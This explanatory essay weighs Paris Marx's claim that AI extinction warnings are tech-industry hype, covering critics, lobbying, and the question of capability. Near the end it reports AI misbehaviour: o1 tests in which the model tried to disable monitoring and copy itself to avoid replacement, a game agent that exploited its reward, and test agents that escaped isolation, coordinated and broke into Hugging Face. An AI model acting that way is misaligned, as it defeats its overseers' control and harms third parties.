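# Paris Marx's argument that warnings of AI extinction are tech-industry hype

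## What Marx argues, and which critics argue alike

Paris Marx is a Canadian critic of the technology industry who hosts the weekly podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and writes the newsletter *Disconnect*. His book *Road to Nowhere* (2022) criticised Silicon Valley's plans for transportation, and in October 2026 he published *Hyperscale: The Ambition and Excess of Big Tech's Data Empires*. The notes to the podcast episode *Generative AI is Not Inevitable* (2025) describe the show as a challenge to the idea that technology alone can move the world forward. Since 2023 Marx has applied that scepticism to the claim that AI could wipe out humanity. He regards the claim as science fiction that helps AI companies and draws attention away from the harm their products do now.

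An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who see such a risk in AI mostly worry about *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. They fear that nobody could control it, and that it might kill people while pursuing goals its makers never intended. Critics call such public warnings "doom talk" or "doomerism", while *extinction warnings* is a more neutral term.

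These warnings reached a mass audience in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and scientists signed it, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

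### The warnings of September 2026

The subject came back with more force three years later. The journalist Casey Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that on 7 September a young researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself. The post drew 159 million views.

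Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend (alignment science), then publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His post drew another 41 million views. Newton points out that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, when Anthropic was far smaller and few people outside the field were listening.

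Within days, the television news anchor Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into what Newton calls "the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face", a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Newton took the warnings seriously but conceded that AI companies make poor messengers, because people can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame and trying to shape regulation in their own favour.

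Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued on 10 September that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized AI companies, still defended Coxon against personal attacks and valued the post as testimony about what staff at the two laboratories think. Four days later, Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called AI extinction a story that the industry itself had imposed.

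### Three claims and a conclusion

Marx (2026) published *The media has the AI threat all wrong* on 25 September. In it, he accuses reporters of "mindlessly echoing" the heads of AI companies. His argument contains three separate claims and takes up only a few paragraphs. He then turns to the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which he presents as a case of harm that AI has already done.

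One of Marx's claims is that the danger is fictional. He has in mind a scenario in which, within ten years, an AI breaks free of its developers and decides to kill humanity. He likens it to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to *The Terminator*, and says such scenarios "will never come into being in the first place". He says people in the technology industry believe otherwise because they have spent more than a decade "slowly deluding themselves" that these plots were close to coming true. The comparison with films and the charge of delusion would explain why a false story caught on, but they do not show that the story is false. To show that, Marx needs a further argument about what AI systems can and cannot do.

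Marx also claims that the warnings serve the companies. A chatbot that might turn on its creators sounds powerful, so talk of the danger makes the products "appear far more capable than they are in practice". He calls this convenient for the executives, but he does not say that they invented the danger to sell their products, which would be hard to reconcile with calling them deluded. His claim allows that an executive may sincerely believe in the danger and also profit from that belief.

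Lee Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, had already named this mechanism *criti-hype*: criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims about its power and so helps to advertise it. Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, was writing before ChatGPT existed about critics outside the industry, such as Shoshana Zuboff, whose work on surveillance by technology firms he thought took their marketing at face value. Other writers soon applied the term to AI. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* uses it for the 2023 pause letter and the newspapers that repeated the letter's claims. The term fits less well there than in Vinsel's own examples, since many of the people who issue extinction warnings build the technology or used to. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, apply the point to opponents of the industry. They argue that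 well-meant protest against "AI" as a single menace confirms the threat narrative that technology leaders use to exaggerate their products' abilities and market value.

Marx's remaining claim is that the warnings draw attention away from present harms, meaning damage that people already attribute to AI products and their makers. Governments had begun to discuss regulation, he writes, and the extinction scenario moves that discussion from "tangible harms" to imaginary ones. This *distraction critique* is the best-known part of his argument and the part he shares with the most people. He extends it beyond AI by opening the essay with climate change and the growing risk of global war, which he thinks deserve the alarm now directed at machines.

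Marx concludes that the press and politicians should stop focusing on the extinction scenario and deal with what generative AI is doing to people today.

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. A warning may be good publicity or bad for business, whether or not it is true, and regulators may neglect workers and users even if nobody is talking about extinction. How much Marx has to prove therefore depends heavily on whether the danger is fictional. If it is, any time a legislature spends on it is wasted, and he needs to show very little about how public attention shifts. If the danger is real, he has to show that concern about it takes attention from present harms and that this loss outweighs whatever the warnings might help to prevent.

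### Earlier versions, 2023 and 2024

Marx held much of this view well before Coxon's post. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he recorded *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us, with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2020. When Gebru brought up longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's far future is a top moral priority, Marx objected that its supporters want people to worry about that future but "not the issues that are really affecting people today". For most of the conversation, though, he criticized optimistic hype. He doubted that chatbots and image generators would put writers and artists out of work, and recalled forecasts from 2015 and 2016 that self-driving cars would soon do the same to drivers. Gebru, rather than Marx, raised the idea of AI as an existential risk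 and mocked it.

The pause letter drew attention to the subject. In *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent w/ Emily M. Bender*, a Tech Won't Save Us episode released on 13 April 2023, Marx and the linguist Emily Bender discussed why Elon Musk was calling for a pause. Near the end of that year, Marx was already calling the danger fictional and contrasting it with present harms. He told readers of Disconnect that the AI scenario to fear was new uses of AI that would affect workers and citizens, "not this bullshit about human-like computers enslaving us".

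Gebru returned in January 2024 for The Nation's episode *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, about the previous year's AI hype, the companies' influence on regulation, and the industry's ties to Israel's military campaign in Gaza. The title is close to the distraction critique, but it refers to hype in general, not just extinction warnings.

Marx's fullest early statement is an article about Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 and began to warn that AI threatens human survival. Marx (2024) wrote *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided views on AI* when Hinton won a Nobel Prize, arguing that Hinton's assertions about risk "could distract us from the real consequences". Hinton had told the BBC that until a few years earlier most experts thought the threat was just science fiction, and Marx replied that it still was. He attributed Hinton's belief to the ELIZA effect,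 the tendency to project human traits onto a computer program, named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users wanted to believe that it understood them. Marx also quoted, with clear approval, Bender's comment to him that people like Hinton would rather fight an "imaginary sci-fi villain" than examine their own part in current harms.

In the Hinton article, Marx treats Hinton as being under an illusion and does not argue that the warnings help anyone sell anything. By September 2026 he had added that commercial charge, and his tone had hardened. In 2024 he said that the warnings "could distract", but by then he was saying that they do distract, and that the events they describe will never happen.

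### Critics who make the same claims

The argument closest to Marx's comes from Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Their August 2023 article in Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, makes all three claims. They call rogue machines a "fantasy", compare reports on existential risk to "glorified press releases", and accuse corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and wage theft by the software that manages workers.

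Hanna and Bender also give a technical reason for disbelief, which Marx's September essay does not. Large language models, they write, produce fluent text with no understanding of its meaning, "let alone the ability to reason". Companies, they say, publish papers that claim to find intelligence in their own products, and people who fear extinction then cite those papers as evidence. Hanna and Bender dismiss such papers as junk science because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Their reasoning is weaker for being tied to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, since a verdict on those systems does not automatically apply to the ones that alarmed Coxon and Hubinger three years later.

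Gebru makes the same three claims with a different emphasis. In the January 2023 episode she told Marx that some developers speak of artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as if they were building a god that might turn out to be a devil. She thought this talk both flattered the companies and helped them avoid blame. If the public comes to see a machine as an agent with a will of its own, people stop asking who built it and who put it to use, and "it makes it easy to evade responsibility and accountability". Her example was the European Union's draft AI Act, from which lobbyists wanted to exempt general-purpose models. Gebru said the exemption would let OpenAI go on promoting a godlike product, attach a notice telling customers to avoid high-risk uses, and leave those customers liable when something went wrong. Marx agreed with her that blame was being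 shifted. Her version of the claim that warnings serve companies is stronger than the one he printed in 2026, because she names a legal benefit that someone could look for.

The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of language models that Gebru and Bender wrote with colleagues. In a reply of 31 March 2023, which Techdirt quotes, the two and two co-authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but rejected its "fearmongering and AI hype" and blamed longtermism for the neglect of actual harms. Their explanation traces the warnings to an ideology, while the commercial explanation traces them to a sales strategy. Marx has used both, and they are compatible as long as people who believe in longtermism can also profit from the warnings.

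Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app, relies mostly on the distraction critique. In June 2023 she said that somebody was using a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. She explained the comparison to Fast Company Middle East, saying that people faced with a program that seems to listen fall into a kind of trance, much as children frighten one another with stories. So Whittaker also thinks the danger is imaginary, but she differs from Marx on who benefits. According to Malay Mail (2023), she worried that the industry had too much influence over efforts to regulate it, and she looked for a remedy in privacy law, labour organising and demands from the people most at risk of harm.

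Whittaker also objects, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, that existential arguments imply a risk is not big enough to care about until it threatens the most privileged people. Low-wage workers are already under threat. Her objection is about whose suffering gets priority, so someone who thought extinction quite likely could still accept it.

Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies how to audit algorithms, makes the narrowest version of the argument. She said in June 2023 that the "sci-fi narrative distracts us from those tractable areas" where work could start at once. Although "sci-fi" signals disbelief, her reasoning is that effort should go where it can achieve something, and regulators know how to test a hiring tool for bias, while nobody knows how to test for a future superintelligence. She did not mention advertising in that remark.

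Because these critics are connected, their agreement adds less support than agreement among the same number of independent critics would. Gebru and Bender write together, as do Bender and Hanna. Marx has hosted all three, Gebru at least three times, and some of his evidence comes from what Bender told him.

### Power instead of false claims

Other critics of the industry think the effort to expose exaggeration is misplaced. Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* (2025), define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. They accept that there is plenty of hype, but argue that getting rid of it all would solve hardly any problems, because the trouble lies in the political projects for which powerful people use AI.

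Blix and Glimmer discuss "Catch and Revoke", a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel the visas of non-citizens over their speech. Such software will flag the wrong people, which an ordinary critic of hype would call a failure. But Blix and Glimmer argue that if the aims are more deportations and less dissent, a wrong match works about as well as a right one, since everyone learns that they could be next. Similarly, they argue that an employer who can threaten to replace staff with a mediocre chatbot can pay them less, and that many companies will accept worse work at a lower price, just as shoppers accept cheap furniture that won't last.

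Blix and Glimmer include "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they want critics to outgrow, and much of Marx's September essay does this. They object that the argument helps investors, who need to hear that a product is worse than its seller says, rather than workers, who are the target of a threat and need ways to fight back, though they do not say the argument is false.

Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green (2026) reach a similar position in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, a paper for AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. They leave aside whether hype is accurate and ask what it accomplishes. They argue that it produces "AI entrenchment", in which power and resources collect in the AI industry, AI spreads quickly through other sectors, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes. Because they don't see inaccuracy as the main problem,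 their remedy is not to teach people how AI really works but contestation, which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread the hype and building collective power to pursue other paths.

Marx's argument is closer to these accounts than his headline suggests. Two of his three claims are about how extinction warnings benefit the industry and affect regulation, and Chowdhary, Zhang and Green ask similar questions. His argument about labour anticipated Blix and Glimmer's by two years. In the January 2023 episode, he told Gebru that technology companies promise to remove the need for human work, but that what follows usually "just degrades the job", as it had for delivery drivers and the badly paid people who label data for AI systems.

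Marx's argument depends more than theirs on AI being weak. He insists that the products are less capable than their makers say, and each advance makes that harder to maintain. Blix and Glimmer's account of wages would still hold if AI improved, as would Marx's own remarks about degraded jobs, because a better chatbot makes the employer's threat more credible. But an argument about power cannot establish that extinction will never happen. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green deliberately set aside whether the industry's stories are true, and a critic who does the same has no grounds for calling the extinction story false.

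## Do extinction warnings serve AI companies?

Marx (2026) had put the commercial charge more bluntly nine days before his essay on the media, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. The news site Zeteo published the piece on 16 September, a day after an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real. According to the subtitle, stories of rogue AI and coming disaster "generate press and impress potential investors". Marx says some people in the industry want the public to accept that humanity may have only ten years left, which he doubts. He advises readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution because its leaders may not be the most trustworthy sources on where the technology is heading.

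### How a warning could pay

Marx's essay on the media adds that a dangerous product looks like a powerful one, the mechanism Vinsel called criti-hype. Other critics suspect that the companies want to help write the rules. When executives signed the 2023 extinction statement, PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* raised the possibility that a call for regulation was partly strategic. Strict rules that cost a large company little can shut out a small one, and legislators tend to ask the people who raised the alarm how to draft them. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules end up serving the firms they govern.

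Richard Seymour gives a fuller account in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He grants that announcing that your own product could wipe out humanity seems a strange way to seek publicity. But he argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling the world that their work matters more than anything else and needs funding to match. Seymour says people who see a 10% chance of extinction keep building AI because they think worse people will develop it if conscientious people don't. "The risk is the justification," he writes. In his account, the warning justifies both starting an AI company and working quickly. Such fears helped justify the founding of OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

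Newton writes that the sense of doom at Anthropic also helps the company by attracting talented people and giving them a purpose, though it sometimes drives them away later.

All of these benefits are plausible. If they were large, though, probably the companies with the most money at stake would warn the most, and the companies that ask for regulation would support it when a bill comes up.

### What executives say and what companies fund

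In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely checked what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, but Elon Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, so a company could make a fortune from AI without warning of extinction.

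The warnings came from the heads of specialised laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Lovely noticed that even they had toned the warnings down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he no longer expected extinction, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention it. Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, which suggests that Altman did not think investors wanted to hear about extinction. A more cynical reading is that the fear helped OpenAI raise money early on and Altman dropped it once it was no longer useful. Lovely accepted that some people may have exploited the fear this way, but he guessed that Altman meant what he wrote in 2015.

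By 2026 the AI labs had changed their tone again, but Meta had not. In August Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay that pushed back against talk of doom, as Obeidallah (2026) recounts in *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity*. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026).

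Anthropic then repeated the warning to investors in an October prospectus for selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a passage from the prospectus on "catastrophic or existential risks to society". The passage is weaker evidence for Marx than it may seem, because American law requires a prospectus to list whatever might go wrong, and Anthropic also listed power shortages and the backlash against data centers. The passage attributes the concern to "researchers and policymakers", among others. It shows that Anthropic thought it could mention extinction and still seek that valuation, but not that the mention raised the valuation.

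Lovely also argued that most of the industry opposes regulation, whatever it says in public. Google, OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers of the most powerful models, and the governor vetoed it. Companies have spent more on lobbying since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes an effort to limit regulation and to shape the rules on data centers and advanced models. But these totals do not show whether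 each company lobbied for or against regulation, and POGO notes that some of them favor more oversight.

The direction is clearer in campaign spending, most of which passes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and allied nonprofits before the 2026 midterm elections.

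The money went to two opposing networks, as Stan (2026) describes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. In June the two networks fought over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

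Lovely's description of an industry united against regulation needs correcting. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that super PACs favoring light regulation spent $27.9 million on elections, while those favoring stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Some of the $44.4 million came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors. But Anthropic also gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred its donations from being spent on elections.

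A company like Anthropic that pays for a campaign to regulate itself may believe its own warnings, or it may want to write the rules. The way to tell is to check whether the rules it supports would burden it as much as its smaller rivals. The suspicion of regulatory capture has also become useful to the campaign's opponents. According to Gage, the backers of Leading the Future, who have billions invested in AI, believe that regulation entrenches large incumbents.

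### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Many people who issue extinction warnings have no AI product to sell. Lovely points to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who never took a job at a large technology company. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that "we do not know how to control these systems". Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants developers to prove that a product is safe before they release it, which would cost every AI company money. Coxon gave up his job. They may still enjoy the attention, and Marx can reply, as he did about Hinton, that they are sincerely mistaken, but he cannot explain their warnings as advertising.

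Employees who stay have more to lose than those who leave. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release their companies' strongest internal models, and that some people want the companies to stop training new ones. Others expect executives to choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "hold back even when it costs us".

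The complaints from Mills's sources would be odd marketing. A model kept inside the company brings in no subscriptions, and staff who accuse their bosses of putting profit first do not reassure investors or customers. Still, the sources are anonymous, and a sceptic could call a model too powerful to release the best advertisement of all. But companies can show that their models are capable without presenting them as dangerous. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

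The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sums up a commercial objection to Marx's claim. If a company persuades people that its product is deadly, they may ask the government to ban it. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. By September, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he had welcomed Marcus's call for a consumer boycott of Anthropic and OpenAI and suggested that Congress might act next.

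Marx does not answer this objection in his essay on the media. Since he thinks the danger is fictional, he could reply that a ban on superintelligence would forbid something nobody can build and leave the companies free to go on selling chatbots. That reply would work for a narrow ban, but the Sanders–Casar bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which is the companies' actual business.

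The public has turned against the industry. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day, and that technology shares then fell on fears of slower construction. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centers and systems whose makers say they will "automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

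It is hard to know how much of this hostility comes from extinction warnings. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, mainly out of concern for the environment and their quality of life. Maney (2026), in *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins*, blames executives for frightening the public, but mainly about jobs. It is also hard to know how much the warnings help AI companies, as Marx argues they do. Anthropic's value rose enormously while its staff were warning of extinction, but its models also became far more capable, and nobody has separated the two effects.

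### Sincere belief that also pays

Marx calls technology executives deluded and says the extinction story is convenient for them. Both can be true, because why one person holds a belief is a separate question from why many people in an industry hold it.

Suppose a hundred honest people consider starting an AI laboratory. Some think AI will never amount to much, and they raise little money. Some think it is so dangerous that nobody should build it, so they never open a laboratory. Others think it is dangerous but safer in their own hands. That belief gives them an urgent reason to build and attracts staff who share their fears, and their laboratories grow. Ten years later, most of the founders still in business sincerely hold the belief that helped them grow.

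Seymour's article supports this account better than its title suggests, since he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak "in good faith". Hubinger's history also fits this account. Newton quotes a 2022 talk, given before Claude existed, in which Hubinger guessed that a model that thought it could kill us would do so.

This is the most defensible version of Marx's claim. It explains why belief in the danger is so common in the laboratories, and it holds even if Huang and Zuckerberg do not issue warnings. But it leaves out the accusation in the Zeteo headline, that the industry wants people to believe in the danger so that it can "fill its pockets". It also does little to explain why Bengio and Russell believe in the danger, since they did not need the belief to build a company. The same process also applies to people who dismiss the danger, since somebody who thought that advanced chips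 might end the world would be unlikely to spend a career selling them.

### Why a motive cannot show that the danger is unreal

An *argument from motive* concludes that a claim is false because the speaker has a stake in it. Marx, however, asks only for caution in the opening of his Zeteo essay. Caution is reasonable, and some arithmetic shows how much a motive can justify.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous, so the probability of danger is 5% before any company issues a warning. Suppose also that companies would warn about 90% of the dangerous technologies and, because warnings are good publicity, 30% of the 950 safe ones. They would then issue 45 true warnings and 285 false ones. About 14% of the warnings would be true, so a warning would nearly triple the probability of danger even though most warnings would be false.

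The result depends on how much more often companies warn when the danger is real. The numbers here are only illustrations:

| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2% |

The top row might describe a speaker with little to gain, such as a professor, and the next a company with something to sell. If a company would warn just as often whether or not the danger was real, its warning is worthless as evidence and the probability stays at 5%. A financial interest can therefore make a warning weaker evidence of danger, or no evidence at all, but it cannot make the warning evidence of safety. A warning would be evidence of safety only if companies warned less often when the danger was real, as in the bottom row. This could happen if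 fear of lawsuits kept them quiet about real danger, but Marx does not argue that it does.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If Huang would call AI harmless whether or not it was, his saying so should not make anyone feel safer. Repeated warnings are also weaker evidence when they come from colleagues who joined a company because they already shared its fears.

Marx, however, says the scenario will never happen, so he starts from a probability close to zero rather than 5%. Tripling that probability leaves it close to zero. He can consistently ignore every warning from the industry, but only because he has already concluded that the danger is fictional. Seymour argues for that conclusion in Jacobin. He says a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that the "goals" researchers ascribe to it are regular outputs, which cannot give rise to new aims such as self-preservation.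 If he is right, extinction is less likely than the warnings imply, regardless of who profits from them.

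## Is the danger science fiction?

If AI could kill everyone, a warning about it deserves attention even when the speaker profits from it. Hubinger puts the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing them before takeoff. A passenger would want to know whether the warning was true, and Boeing's motives would matter only as evidence for or against it.

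Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, also argues to readers of the socialist magazine Jacobin that suspecting a speaker of hype cannot replace examining the evidence. Phillips concedes that sceptics have reasons for doubt. The same industry promoted crypto and the metaverse, and earlier predictions of doom, from the Y2K computer bug to "grey goo" nanotechnology, came to nothing. But as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, false alarms do not mean that there is no real danger.

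### Four claims run together

Marx calls it impossible that chatbots will "gain sentience and go after their creators". This combines four claims: that chatbots will become sentient, that AI will become far more capable, that it could act against its makers' wishes, and that it could kill everyone. A person could accept some of these claims without accepting the rest. They might expect AI to outperform every living scientist and still obey, or expect it to disobey but think people would stop it long before it killed everyone.

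Sentience is the capacity to feel, for example to suffer or enjoy something. AI safety writers, who hold that advanced AI may escape human control and that this calls for action now, say their argument does not depend on AI being sentient. Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the essay that Zeteo paired with Marx's. His premise is about AI's intelligence, not its feelings. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) predicts that everyone on Earth will most likely die if anyone builds "smarter-than-human AI using anything remotely like the current techniques".

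In a 2025 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares explained how such a machine could kill people without hating them. If it did not care about people and used the world's resources for its own ends, people would die as a side effect, just as ants do when road builders with no ill will towards them destroy their anthills.

A machine's "own ends" need not involve an inner life either. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding some results over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the habits it picks up may differ from the ones they wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but learned to collect the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing. Soares fears the same fault in a system intelligent enough to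 resist correction.

Marx's essay on the media came out ten days after Soares's and does not address this version of the argument. He might reply (this is a reconstruction) that "sentience" was loose shorthand, and that his real objection is that chatbots don't understand or pursue anything. In his article on Hinton, Marx wrote that programs like ChatGPT "only appear to be intelligent" because their designers made them mimic human language. He also cited the science fiction author Ted Chiang, who called the technology "autocomplete on steroids". This version of the objection is about what AI can do, which people can check by observing AI systems.

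Soares is also far more pessimistic than most people who worry about AI. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Showing that Soares is too pessimistic would not show that Hubinger is too.

### Newton and Marx in December 2024

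Almost two years before Coxon's post, Newton had accused sceptics of ignoring what AI could do. In his Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he sorted critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users by then. Newton listed things AI had done in 2024, such as reproducing the lost voice of a patient with ALS, a paralysing disease, and piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh.

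Newton wrote that sceptics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers raised the ceiling. His main example was Marcus, who had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 later got them all right. Marcus answered that companies train new models on the published examples, and that the models still fail on slight variations.

Newton also cited OpenAI's published test results for o1, its newest model. In one test, testers led o1 to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. In another, it found memos about its planned replacement, and in 2% of cases it tried to copy itself elsewhere and overwrite the new model. Newton thought this was probably no reason to panic, since the testers had left o1 free to be devious.

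Marx replied in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*. He called Newton's two-camp framing dishonest, because "AI can both suck and be dangerous", and said that many of the stories on Newton's list did not show what Newton suggested. He reminded readers that Newton had come to regret keeping an open mind about crypto. He wrote that artificial general intelligence was "little more than a sci-fi dream" and that there was little reason to think generative AI would keep improving exponentially forever. He did not mention the o1 tests.

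Marx was right that a weak system can be dangerous. Marcus made the same point in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, arguing that a program that can't tell true from false can still produce propaganda, and that an army can still use an unreliable one to aim weapons.

The point about exponential improvement is weaker. Marcus had raised it with Newton too, saying that "babies double in size every month or two until they don't". Babies do stop doubling, but they end up much bigger than they started. AI could likewise overtake people before it stops improving.

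### What AI can do in December 2026

Two years later, the evidence clearly supports Newton on capability. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using software tools, often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis went beyond what any mathematician had managed without AI.

The ELIZA effect cannot account for this. It may explain why somebody chatting with a program credits it with understanding, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how people feel about its author. The theorem is proved whether or not the model understands the mathematics, and a cyberattack would do the same damage either way.

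Marx can still say that companies oversell particular products, but he can no longer cite the general weakness of AI as a reason to think it will never be dangerous.

None of this makes extinction likely. A model can fail thousands of times in private before it finds a proof, because a computer can check each attempt, but nobody can practise taking over the world that way. Being good at mathematics also does not give a system a reason to try to take over.

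### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident Hawley is investigating is better evidence on whether AI will act against its makers' wishes. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. It had reduced the usual safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. OpenAI reports that they found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data.

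Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records, without pay from OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part.

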